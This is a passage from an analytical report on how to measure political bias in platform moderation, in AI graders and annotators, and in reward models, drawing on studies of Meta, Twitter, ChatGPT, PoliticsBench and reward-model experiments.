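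This answers most of the objection. However, the lowest-rated sites included Before It's News and Real News Right Now, and people may distrust a site because they have never heard of it. A site's reputation is also only a rough guide to whether a particular article is true. Renault and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, point out that most posts contain no link at all. Their own study of Community Notes looks at individual posts, so it does not depend on site ratings or links. Users proposed 60% of their notes on Republicans' posts and 40% on Democrats'. Among the notes that people who usually disagree both found helpful, the split was 70% to 30%. If partisan complaints had caused the original gap, requiring agreement should have narrowed it, but the gap widened.

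The Trump group probably did share more misinformation, and unequal suspensions don't prove bias when the base rates differ. But this doesn't show that Twitter was even-handed, and the researchers don't claim that it does. The fourfold gap in links can't be matched directly to the 4.4-fold gap in suspensions, because nobody outside the company knows how the risk of suspension rose with the number of bad links. If Twitter suspended only the most extreme sharers, an even-handed policy could have produced a gap much larger than 4.4-fold, and the real figure would then suggest leniency towards Trump supporters.

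The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account, and many of the suspensions may have been unrelated to news. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, after which several platforms banned Trump. To count errors, someone would need to check a random sample of suspended and unsuspended accounts from each group against Twitter's rules.

The study found similar differences in sharing in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. It cautions that people who post about politics aren't typical of their parties' voters and that the pattern could change. It adds that its argument would be the same if liberals were the ones sharing more misinformation and losing more accounts.

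### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the threatened eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, grew into a war between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. That September the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an investigation by a body not associated with either side. The Board wanted to know whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including when it used automation (Meta, 2025).

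In September 2022, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) announced the results of a review that Meta had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). With access that outside researchers normally lack, BSR examined individual moderation cases in Arabic and Hebrew, including the actions of human reviewers and automated systems, and interviewed Meta's staff.

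BSR's review found that Meta removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. SMEX, a digital-rights group that had followed the dispute, reports that the excessive removals mostly affected Palestinian content. It also quotes the finding that Meta's systems proactively detected potentially violating Arabic content at significantly higher rates than Hebrew content. A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, but BSR based its conclusion about the direction of the errors at least partly on the cases themselves.

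Much of the asymmetry arose because Meta had a moderation model for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew model, its software couldn't wrongly flag harmless Hebrew posts that looked hostile, but it also missed every hostile one, which stayed up unless a user reported it. The Arabic model, meanwhile, made mistakes on Palestinian Arabic. According to SMEX, the review found no hard evidence of intentional bias. A company that builds a model for one language first will produce this kind of asymmetry even without intending to.

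Both kinds of error hurt Palestinians, because wrongly removing Arabic posts silenced Palestinian speakers and missing violations in Hebrew left up incitement against Palestinians. But language is only a rough guide to which side a post supports. About a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arabs, and some of the harshest critics of Israel's government write in Hebrew.

Some of the removals were correct under Meta's own rules. The review, as quoted by Lawfare, attributed the treatment of Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users partly to mistakes and partly to Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations. The United States lists Hamas as a terrorist organisation, and Meta restricts praise of such groups. A moderator that applied this rule without mistakes would presumably still remove more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones. Better models can't change that part of the gap because it results from the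 rule.

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out ten and part of another four, said it was assessing six, and declined one, which was to fund public research on how platforms' policies should relate to counterterrorism law. Meta marked the first recommendation, to review whether it needed rules on the glorification of violence, as being implemented. That was less of a change than it sounds, since Meta noted that its policies already covered praise of violence connected with dangerous organisations.

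Meta has since introduced a Hebrew model for hostile speech. It also says its newest AI systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. These changes address the lack of models for some languages, but a system that covers a language can still perform poorly on one of its dialects. To show that the gap has closed, Meta would have to repeat BSR's comparison and publish the miss rate and wrong-removal rate for each language.

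### Meta's change to AI moderation

The new systems are taking over quickly. As of June 2026, Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of reviews for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only after it has consistently done better than existing methods. People still make the final decision on some serious matters, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta says it evaluates fairness but gives no results by political side.

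According to Harrison Dupré, employees told *The Guardian* for an article of 25 November 2026 that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts that broke no rule. They also said that some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. These employees are well placed to notice problems, but their accounts don't show how common the mistakes are or whose posts they affect most.

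Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average, a claim mentioned in the first section. That average can improve while one side's treatment gets worse. If human reviewers wrongly removed 500 posts from each of two sides, and AI then reduced the total by 13%, to 870, one side could still have more than 500 posts wrongly removed.

| Posts wrongly removed | Side A | Side B | Total |
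|---|---|---|---|
| By human reviewers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| By AI, if the errors are even | 435 | 435 | 870 |
| By AI, if the errors are one-sided | 270 | 600 | 870 |

Meta's claim would be equally true in the last two rows. In the last row, side B loses 20% more harmless posts than before and more than twice as many as side A.

The average may also hide differences between subjects. Meta says that in early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. If, for example, 30 of every 100 mistakes had been in that area, a 60% cut would remove 18 of them. If the total fell by only 13, mistakes on everything else, including politics, would have risen from 70 to 75. A fall in the total doesn't rule this out, and nobody outside Meta knows whether anything like it happened.

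Comparing the AI with Meta's experienced reviewers would also miss any bias that the two share.

### What platforms publish about their errors

Since late 2025, Meta has regularly reported precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures at about 91% and 92% for the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was wrong. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted in the third quarter of 2025. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

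According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers relabel a sample of the content Meta has acted against. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. This sample can't reveal violations that Meta missed. The result is a single figure for each platform, which combines multiple languages and covers most of Meta's enforcement actions. That figure can hide differences between groups of users. If 80% of Facebook's removals came from groups with 95% precision and 20% from groups with 75%, the global figure would still be 91%.

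A quarterly figure can also obscure a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what it calls a very brief period at the end of 2025. If the bug had occurred in the last week of an election campaign and affected one party's supporters more, the quarterly average would hardly have shown it.

Prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks the rules, is the closest thing to a published measure of misses. It rises when Meta misses more, but also when people post more rule-breaking content. Graphic violence became more prevalent on both platforms in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. Changes in labelling also affect the estimate. The measured prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose in 2025, and Meta says this was largely because it had trained its reviewers differently.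 Meta now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI overlooks the same posts as the AI that moderates, the estimate will leave them out too.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states. This breakdown could reveal that a platform moderates one language much worse than another, but it would not have revealed the problem BSR found, because neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official language of the EU.

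The Act doesn't require platforms to break down their figures by political side. Language is a poor substitute in most countries, because the left and the right write in the same one. Meta also reports account restrictions and the reasons for them by member state, but these counts include justified restrictions as well as mistaken ones. Platforms have good reasons not to record every user's politics, but they could run mirrored tests on their own systems and publish the results without using any data about users.

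### ChatGPT's warning about Republican fundraising links

In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, the Republican Party's main online fundraising platform, might be unsafe. It gave no such warning for links to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. OpenAI called this a technical glitch, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents.

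The two links are nearly a mirrored pair, and the verdict on WinRed was clearly the wrong one because the site is legitimate. "Yes" means "warn", so this was a false positive against a Republican organisation. The error was serious because a safety warning in an election year can cost a campaign donations.

But this incident can't establish an error rate, because everyone who saw the warning saw the same error about the same website. An auditor would want to know how ChatGPT treated hundreds of other political links, including those of candidates, local parties and campaign groups on both sides. ChatGPT may have wrongly warned about a few Democratic sites without anyone noticing, or WinRed may have been one of many Republican sites affected. People also notice and publicise such errors because they look partisan, so a collection of these incidents would overstate how often errors are one-sided.

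OpenAI's explanation that this was a glitch doesn't make the cause clear either. A faulty entry in a list of suspicious sites could have affected one party by chance, without any model being involved. Or a model could have learned to associate one party's fundraising appeals with scams. That would probably affect other Republican links too, so testing them would help to tell the two causes apart.

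### The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could in principle obtain the records that outsiders lack. In February 2025 it opened an inquiry into "tech censorship", which its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said would help show how companies might have broken the law by silencing Americans. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reports that the agency invited users who had been banned, demonetised or otherwise restricted to submit their stories by 21 May.

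Users' stories about wrongly removed posts can identify cases worth investigating, but they can't show how often a platform errs or whether its errors affect one side more. The stories come from people with a grievance, and users don't report their own posts when a platform wrongly leaves them up.

The FTC then pursued individual companies. In January 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of websites, asked the agency to withdraw a demand for information issued in an investigation of alleged advertising boycotts against conservative sites. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Extends Ad Boycott Probe a Judge Said Violates Free Speech* (2026) notes that a federal judge had already found the investigation to be retaliation against an advocacy group for its speech. In February, Ferguson wrote to Apple about a study by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, which claimed that Apple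 News kept right-leaning outlets out of its most prominent positions. The claims concerned how often Apple featured each side's outlets, which is a selection rate, not an error rate.

By late August the FTC was considering suing YouTube, according to MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Федеральна торгова комісія США розслідує діяльність YouTube через політику соціальних мереж*, relays a Bloomberg report that preparations were at a late stage. Investigators were examining whether YouTube had broken its own terms when it banned accounts or demoted content, and so misled users who had signed up. The FTC had not accused the company of anything, and the investigation could still end without action.

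Ferguson's legal theory is narrower than the political complaint. He acknowledges that the First Amendment protects a platform's right to choose what it carries, so the FTC's case depends on whether a company misrepresented its rules. Lambert and Cooper (2026), in *Fake News*, expect even this approach to fail in court. They also dispute the premise that the big platforms systematically and unjustifiably suppress conservative views.

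If the FTC sued and won, it would have shown that YouTube removed material its published rules allowed. That would be valuable evidence of false positives, but it wouldn't show that YouTube wrongly removed conservatives' material more often than liberals'.

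## Do AI graders and annotators score both sides by the same standard?

Anyone can test a grader or an annotator (a model that labels texts for researchers) without a platform's cooperation by sending it the same text twice and changing only the stated author. Such tests show that a party's name can change the verdict substantially. But few of them measure errors, and the direction of the change depends on the topic and the model's instructions.

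### The same statement under different party names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They showed each statement once with no party name and once with each of four names, so that "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became a promise by "We Greens", "We Social Democrats" and so on. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama then classed every statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. Each model did this ten times, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer. Their regression across the four models implies these shares:

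| Party named | Rated positive | Rated negative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 33% |
| Greens (left) | 56% | 22% |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 49% | 27% |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 40% | 35% |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 26% | 50% |

The models rated the same statements positive more than twice as often under the Greens' name as under the Freedom Party's. The People's Party's name had a small effect, which was statistically significant only when the regression allowed for differences between statements.

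The experiment copies one that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer ran in 2018 with ten human coders, who saw each statement under one randomly chosen condition. The coders also rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect on their ratings.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names sway the models more than they sway people. In a regression that allows for differences between statements, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive rating by 45.6 percentage points for the models and 22 for the humans. The table shows a rise of only 14 points for the models because it averages over all 200 statements, many of which are presumably too clear for a name to change the rating. The 45.6 applies to a typical statement, which the models would otherwise have called neutral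 about three quarters of the time. Part of the difference between models and humans may also be an artefact, because taking the most frequent of ten model answers removes random variation that remains in the human ratings. In this kind of regression, less random variation makes an effect look larger.

These figures are shifts in ratings, not error rates, because nobody established the right rating for each statement. Whether a shift is a mistake depends on what the ratings are meant to capture. Someone judging what the Freedom Party means by a "modern and objective" policy should consider the party's record, but should ignore it when judging only what the sentence says. A researcher comparing manifestos with such ratings would find the Greens and the Freedom Party 30 points apart even if their manifestos were identical.

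Comparing a model's ratings with those of human coders may not show whether the model scores both sides by the same standard. GPT-4o's agreement with the coders was 0.68 when the party named was the Social Democrats and 0.37 when it was the Freedom Party, where 1 is full agreement. But the coders had also seen party names, so the lower agreement doesn't show whether the model's ratings or the coders' were worse.

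### Sorting news articles into left, centre and right

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to classify news articles as left, centre or right, and compared the answers with the labels in an existing dataset. They subtracted the number of leftward errors from the number of rightward errors, such as calling a left-wing article right-wing, and scaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. A score of 0.48 means that about 74% of the errors were rightward.

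| Model | Elections | Race | Immigration | LGBT issues | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48* | −0.09 | 0.23* | 0.27* | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23* | −0.52* | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20* | −0.49* | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15* | −0.61* | −0.12* | −0.21* | −0.12 |

An asterisk marks a score unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the four models erred mostly rightward on elections and mostly leftward on race, so testing them on one topic would have been misleading about the other.

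The scores compare numbers of errors, so they also depend on how many articles the test includes from each side. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of the articles from each side. If the test contains 600 left-wing articles and 200 right-wing ones, the model can make up to 120 rightward errors but only 40 leftward ones, for a score of 0.5, which is about GPT-4o mini's score on elections. But the mix of articles can't explain why GPT-4o mini and Gemini erred in opposite directions on immigration, since both models read the same articles.

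The definition of an error's direction might explain some of that. As published, it counts a right-wing article labelled "centre" as a leftward error, but doesn't list a left-wing article labelled "centre" as a rightward one. A model that called every article "centre" would then score −1, although it treated both sides alike. Gemini was the most prone to choose "centre". It also misclassified left-wing articles more often than the other models did, and right-wing ones less often. That is hard to reconcile with its negative scores if the researchers counted both kinds of "centre" error. The results also include errors on centre articles, although the methods section says that the researchers removed those articles.

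The study therefore shows that models make different kinds of error, but not which side's articles they misread more often. Publishing each model's error rates on left-wing and right-wing articles would show this.

### A balanced answer that scores as left-wing

Some researchers use AI judges to measure the political lean of other models. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) has models play characters in political disputes. Three judges rate how strongly each response shows five liberal and five conservative traits, and a formula turns the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Khetan and Khetan chose the judges to span the political range they had seen in early tests, with Grok-4.1 at the right end, GPT-4.1 mini at the left end, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the middle.

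As a check, the judges scored three control answers. On average, a clearly left-leaning answer scored +50.1, a balanced one +15.5, and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3. The judges easily told the three apart, but they placed the balanced answer about 35 points from the left-leaning one and 78 from the right-leaning one.

Error rates can't be calculated from these scores because each is for a single text. The right-leaning answer may simply have been more extreme than the left-leaning one, and conservatives might not have considered the balanced answer balanced. The judges' politics may not explain the scores either. Khetan and Khetan picked the judges for their different leanings, but the judges' scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

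The scoring scale is another possible cause. The ten traits include "nuanced pragmatism", which appears to count as liberal, and "moral certainty", which appears to count as conservative. A balanced answer is almost by definition nuanced and uncertain, so even a fair judge would score it as somewhat left-wing.

Whatever its cause, the offset affects what the benchmark seems to show. Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok scored −8. If 15.5 were the true centre, Llama, the most left-leaning model, would be 23 points left of it and Grok 23 points right. One control answer is far too little evidence for such a correction. A better check would use dozens of answers that people from both camps agreed were balanced.

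### A persona can reverse which side a model protects

The persona experiment by Civelli and colleagues, described in the first section, shows how much the instructions can matter. The researchers started with 200,000 short descriptions of fictional people and had each model answer a political questionnaire in character. They then picked the 200 personas furthest to the left on economic questions and the 200 furthest to the right, and had the models judge posts attacking political groups. For attacks on the two main American parties, the results were:

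| Model | Persona | Attacks on Democrats flagged | Attacks on Republicans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Left | 49.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Right | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Left | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Right | 49.0% | 68.0% |

All of these posts have the reference label "hateful", so any post a model didn't flag is a miss. Llama-3.1-70B's left-wing personas favoured Democrats by 9 points, and its right-wing personas favoured Republicans by 19. The attacks on Republicans may have been easier to recognise, so the 28-point swing between the two sets of personas is more informative than either figure alone.

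The swing was 12 points for Qwen and 3 for the smaller Llama. The larger Llama followed its persona's loyalties much more closely than the smaller one did, so replacing a small model with a more capable one could make this problem worse.

A separate set of 10,000 posts about groups such as religions and races included harmless posts, which the political set did not. With left-libertarian personas, Llama-3.1-70B missed 17% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless ones, compared with 26% and about 20% with right-authoritarian personas. These rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. Accuracy differed by only one point, and the left-libertarian personas' fewer misses came with more wrong flags, which suggests that they mainly had a lower threshold for flagging a post as hateful.

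These figures show how far a persona can shift a model's judgments. Few companies would tell a moderation model to play an extremist, and ordinary instructions probably have a smaller effect. But a persona that doesn't look political can still have a political lean. According to the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), the personas ranged from schoolteachers and musicians to political activists. An operator who gives a grader any character should test it on both sides' material with and without that character.

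### Examples can make a grader too lenient

Operators often put a few worked examples in a grader's instructions. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested what happens when most of the examples end in the same verdict. The task had nothing to do with politics. Llama-3.1-8B compared short answers about video clips with the correct answers and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two question sets, and another AI settled their disagreements. For the first question set, the counts give these rates, where a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepted:

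| Examples that end in acceptance | Answers accepted | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58% | 38% | 27% |
| 2 of 4 (first version) | 56% | 46% | 37% |
| 2 of 4 (second version) | 55% | 38% | 32% |
| 3 of 4 | 86% | 76% | 6% |

In the reference labels, 56.5% of the answers were accepted. When the grader was given three examples of accepted answers, its acceptance rate was almost 30 percentage points higher than that. With three examples of rejected answers, its rate didn't fall below 56.5%. On the second question set, where the reference rate was 63.5%, the grader accepted 83% of answers when most of the examples were accepted answers and 64% when most were rejected ones.

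By the formulas in the first section, the grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') was about 0.9 with mostly rejecting examples and 0.8 with mostly accepting ones. The examples changed its threshold far more than this ability. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model was already inclined to accept, so accepting examples reinforced that inclination and rejecting ones had to overcome it. They didn't record the internal scores needed to test this.

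The evidence for a one-way effect is thin because it comes from one small model and a single set of mostly accepting examples, which also had a different mix of question types. Examples skewed more heavily towards rejection might have lowered acceptance.

Skewed examples can also change how far apart two camps appear, even if the grader's error rates are the same for both. Suppose 80% of one camp's answers and 50% of the other's are correct. With the error rates in the table's first row, the grader would accept 66% and 56%, a gap of about 11 points. With the last row's rates, it would accept 90% and 85%, a gap of about 5. The error rates themselves might differ between camps if the accepting examples all came from one camp and the rejecting ones from the other, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test that.

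### How Anthropic and OpenAI check their graders

AI companies use graders to test whether their own chatbots are politically even-handed. A one-sided grader could hide a real bias in a chatbot or report one that doesn't exist.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair covered the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as arguing for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a chatbot's two responses were equally helpful. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

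To validate the grader, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same responses. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on even-handedness for 94% of pairs and with OpenAI's GPT-5 for 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound because graders could often agree by chance. The six chatbots in the test averaged about 90% on even-handedness. Two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree on 82% of them. Agreement of 92% would then be only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement also can't reveal a political lean that the graders share.

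According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 prompts, the gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response politely avoided the request or one side got a clearly more persuasive answer, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Anthropic doesn't report which political side got the weaker answer in those pairs. If it was usually the same side, GPT-5's leniency would hide a bias against that side.

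OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test covering 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from an emotionally charged liberal wording to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, gives each response a bias score from 0 to 1. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity and used them to check and refine the grader. It does not publish how often the grader was right. Even the reference answers scored above zero, which OpenAI attributes to a strict scoring guide.

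OpenAI reports that charged liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may be more easily swayed by liberal users, or the grader may detect bias more readily in answers to liberal questions, in which case the models could be equally biased in both directions. OpenAI could help separate these explanations by reporting the grader's scores for its reference answers separately for liberal and conservative questions. If the grader rated the answers to liberal questions as more biased, although OpenAI considered both sets equally objective, the grader would be at least part of the cause.

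In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model performed similarly to its predecessors on bias. That finding is about the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the grader treats both sides alike.

Either company could test that directly. It could take pairs of responses in which one is plainly better, give the better one to the left in half the pairs and to the right in the other half, and measure how often the grader misses the imbalance in each direction. To measure false alarms, it would also need balanced pairs, and the grader would have to name the side it judged the chatbot to have favoured.

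### Does hiding identities help?

Removing names is an obvious way to keep them from swaying a judge, and Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Poli-Bias* with a judge of responses about international conflicts. They gave seven models fictional scenarios, such as the bombing of an apartment building, and swapped the attacking and victim countries. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each model's two responses, scored how unequally they treated the countries from 0 to 15, and named any country that was treated more favorably.

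To test whether the judge's own view of the countries affected its verdicts, the researchers hid the countries' identities in 1,050 pairs of responses. They replaced names with "Country X" and "Country Y" and also masked capitals, leaders and other identifying details. The unequal-treatment scores fell by an average of 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension, and by 0.05 for fictional countries, which had no real identity to hide. Knowing the countries therefore added very little to the scores, about 0.2 points out of 15.

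The verdicts on who was favoured changed more. With the names hidden, the share of verdicts in a country's favour moved towards an even split for 11 of 24 countries. It fell from 78% to 50% for Israel, from 79% to 54% for the United States and from 84% to 65% for South Korea, but only from 82% to 72% for Ukraine. The samples were small. Between Iran and Israel, for example, the judge said Iran had come off better in 4 of 31 pairs with the names visible and in 10 of 28 with them hidden. Still, checking only the average score would have missed the change.

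None of these figures is an error rate, and the masked verdicts are not necessarily the better ones. Masking may have kept a prior opinion of Israel from affecting the judge's verdicts. Or it may have removed the place names the judge needed to apply its knowledge of the conflict and detect a real slant in a response. Abboud and colleagues say their experiment can't tell which explanation is right.

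Thorough masking also takes work. When the researchers replaced only the countries' names, a second judge, GLM-4.7, could still identify both countries in 43% to 45% of the real pairs. Removing the other clues as well reduced this to about 10%. GLM-4.7 was also biased towards one of the two placeholders, which made its masked verdicts on who was favoured unusable. Anyone who masks identities should therefore swap the placeholders and average the results.

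Masking the party name would have worked perfectly in the Austrian experiment, because the five versions of each statement differ only in that name. Masking suits tasks where the source shouldn't matter and the text doesn't reveal it. It helps much less with grading political arguments. An essay in favour of tighter immigration limits makes its position clear, so hiding the author's party won't stop a grader from marking it down for that position.

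Masking identities can also remove facts the judge needs, such as who is using a reclaimed slur or which president a claim is about. In such cases, a better approach is to run the judge twice, once with the identity visible and once with it hidden, and have people from both sides review the texts whose verdicts change.

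## Do reward models prefer one side's statements?

Most reward models that researchers have tested on political statements gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Most of the statements express values and have no reference label, so the difference in scores isn't an error rate. The tests also don't show where the preference comes from.

### How a reward model learns its scores

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt. A human rater or another AI picks the better answer in each pair, and the reward model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for turning two scores into a preference, known as the Bradley–Terry model. For one answer that supports the left and one that supports the right, it is

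P(left preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of left − score of right)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. It rises to 62% if the left's answer scores 0.5 higher and to 88% if it scores 2 higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

During training, the reward model's penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 0.5 in the left's favour, the penalty is 0.47 if the rater chose the left's answer and 0.97 if the rater chose the right's. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total penalty, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the shares of raters who chose each answer.

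The make-up of the rater pool can therefore create a gap by itself. Suppose all raters choose the answer that supports their own side, and 60% of them are on the left. The reward gap that best fits their choices is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, in the left's favour. If 60% were on the right, the same two answers would have an equally large gap in the right's favour.

A score gap is an error only if there is a reason to score the two answers equally or in the opposite order. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar distinction (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). It attributes a systematic tilt in the reward to bad specification when a program can check whether an answer is correct, and to people's preferences when the reward comes from those preferences. A reward model that scores a false claim about unemployment above a true one has made an error, whichever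 side the claim helps. Scoring an argument for a higher minimum wage above an argument against it may not be an error, unless the two are equally well argued or the developer intended the model to be neutral.

### 13,855 pairs of political statements

Much of the debate about reward models and politics starts from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024). Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports a woman's right to choose an abortion, and the right-leaning statement calls for abortion to be illegal because it takes a human life.

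The researchers scored the statements with three open reward models that other teams had trained on human preferences: one from the RAFT project, one from OpenAssistant, and UltraRM. All three gave the left's statements a higher average score. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

To compare models that use different scales, Fulay and colleagues divided each gap by the standard deviation of the scores. Even if the left's statements score higher on average, the right's can score higher in many individual pairs. If the gap were half a standard deviation, and the scores followed a bell curve and were unrelated within pairs, the right's statement would score higher in about 36% of pairs.

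Human raters' politics could have produced these gaps, so the researchers also trained reward models without any human preferences. They took three sizes of Pythia, a family of open LLMs, and trained the models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. The left's statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

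Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left lean. The first was that the truthfulness data contained political content. They found such content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, but they had removed it before training and the reward models still leaned left.

The second possible explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to score statements containing it lower. The researchers trained a simple model based only on words and short phrases. If wording were responsible, this model should show the same lean as the Pythia models. It did on the AI-written facts, but on the other three datasets its results had no clear relation to theirs. Style may therefore explain the lean in one of the four datasets. The test can't rule out subtler features that a word-counting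 model would miss, such as a confident or scornful tone.

### The lean depends on the topic

Fulay and colleagues also ran a regression to see which topics had the largest gaps. It implies the following differences in average score. A minus sign means that the left's statements scored higher, and a plus sign that the right's did. The two columns use different scales, so topics can be compared only within a column.

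| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both groups of models scored the right's statements higher on taxation. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the gap in the first column could easily be due to chance, but the gap in the second probably isn't. The models trained on truthfulness also clearly favoured the right on the death penalty, while those trained on human preferences favoured the left.

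### What the test can't show

The statements are matched by topic, but they differ in more than political side. In the example on LGBTQ+ rights, the left-leaning statement supports the same rights and protections for LGBTQ+ people as for other citizens, which many conservatives would accept. The right-leaning one opposes same-sex marriage and says LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A reward model may score the second statement lower because it is hostile, and might do the same to a hostile left-leaning statement. The paper says that GPT-3.5 received instructions to keep the two sides similar in style and length, but the prompt printed in the paper contains no such instruction. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasively for one side.

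The models are also old. The three ready-made reward models come from projects published in 2023, and the largest Pythia model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Above all, most of the pairs have no reference label, so the study measured scores, not errors. To count errors, researchers would need pairs with one true and one false statement, balanced between the sides like the test pairs proposed in the previous section for Anthropic's and OpenAI's graders. For questions of value, they would need mirrored pairs that both sides had approved.

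### Whose opinions score highest?

Elle used real survey questions instead of AI-written statements. She gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income and party. Elle stresses that such questions have no correct answers, so the results describe similarity of opinion, not error.

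The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were further from people with more extreme political ideologies. The rankings of groups were largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

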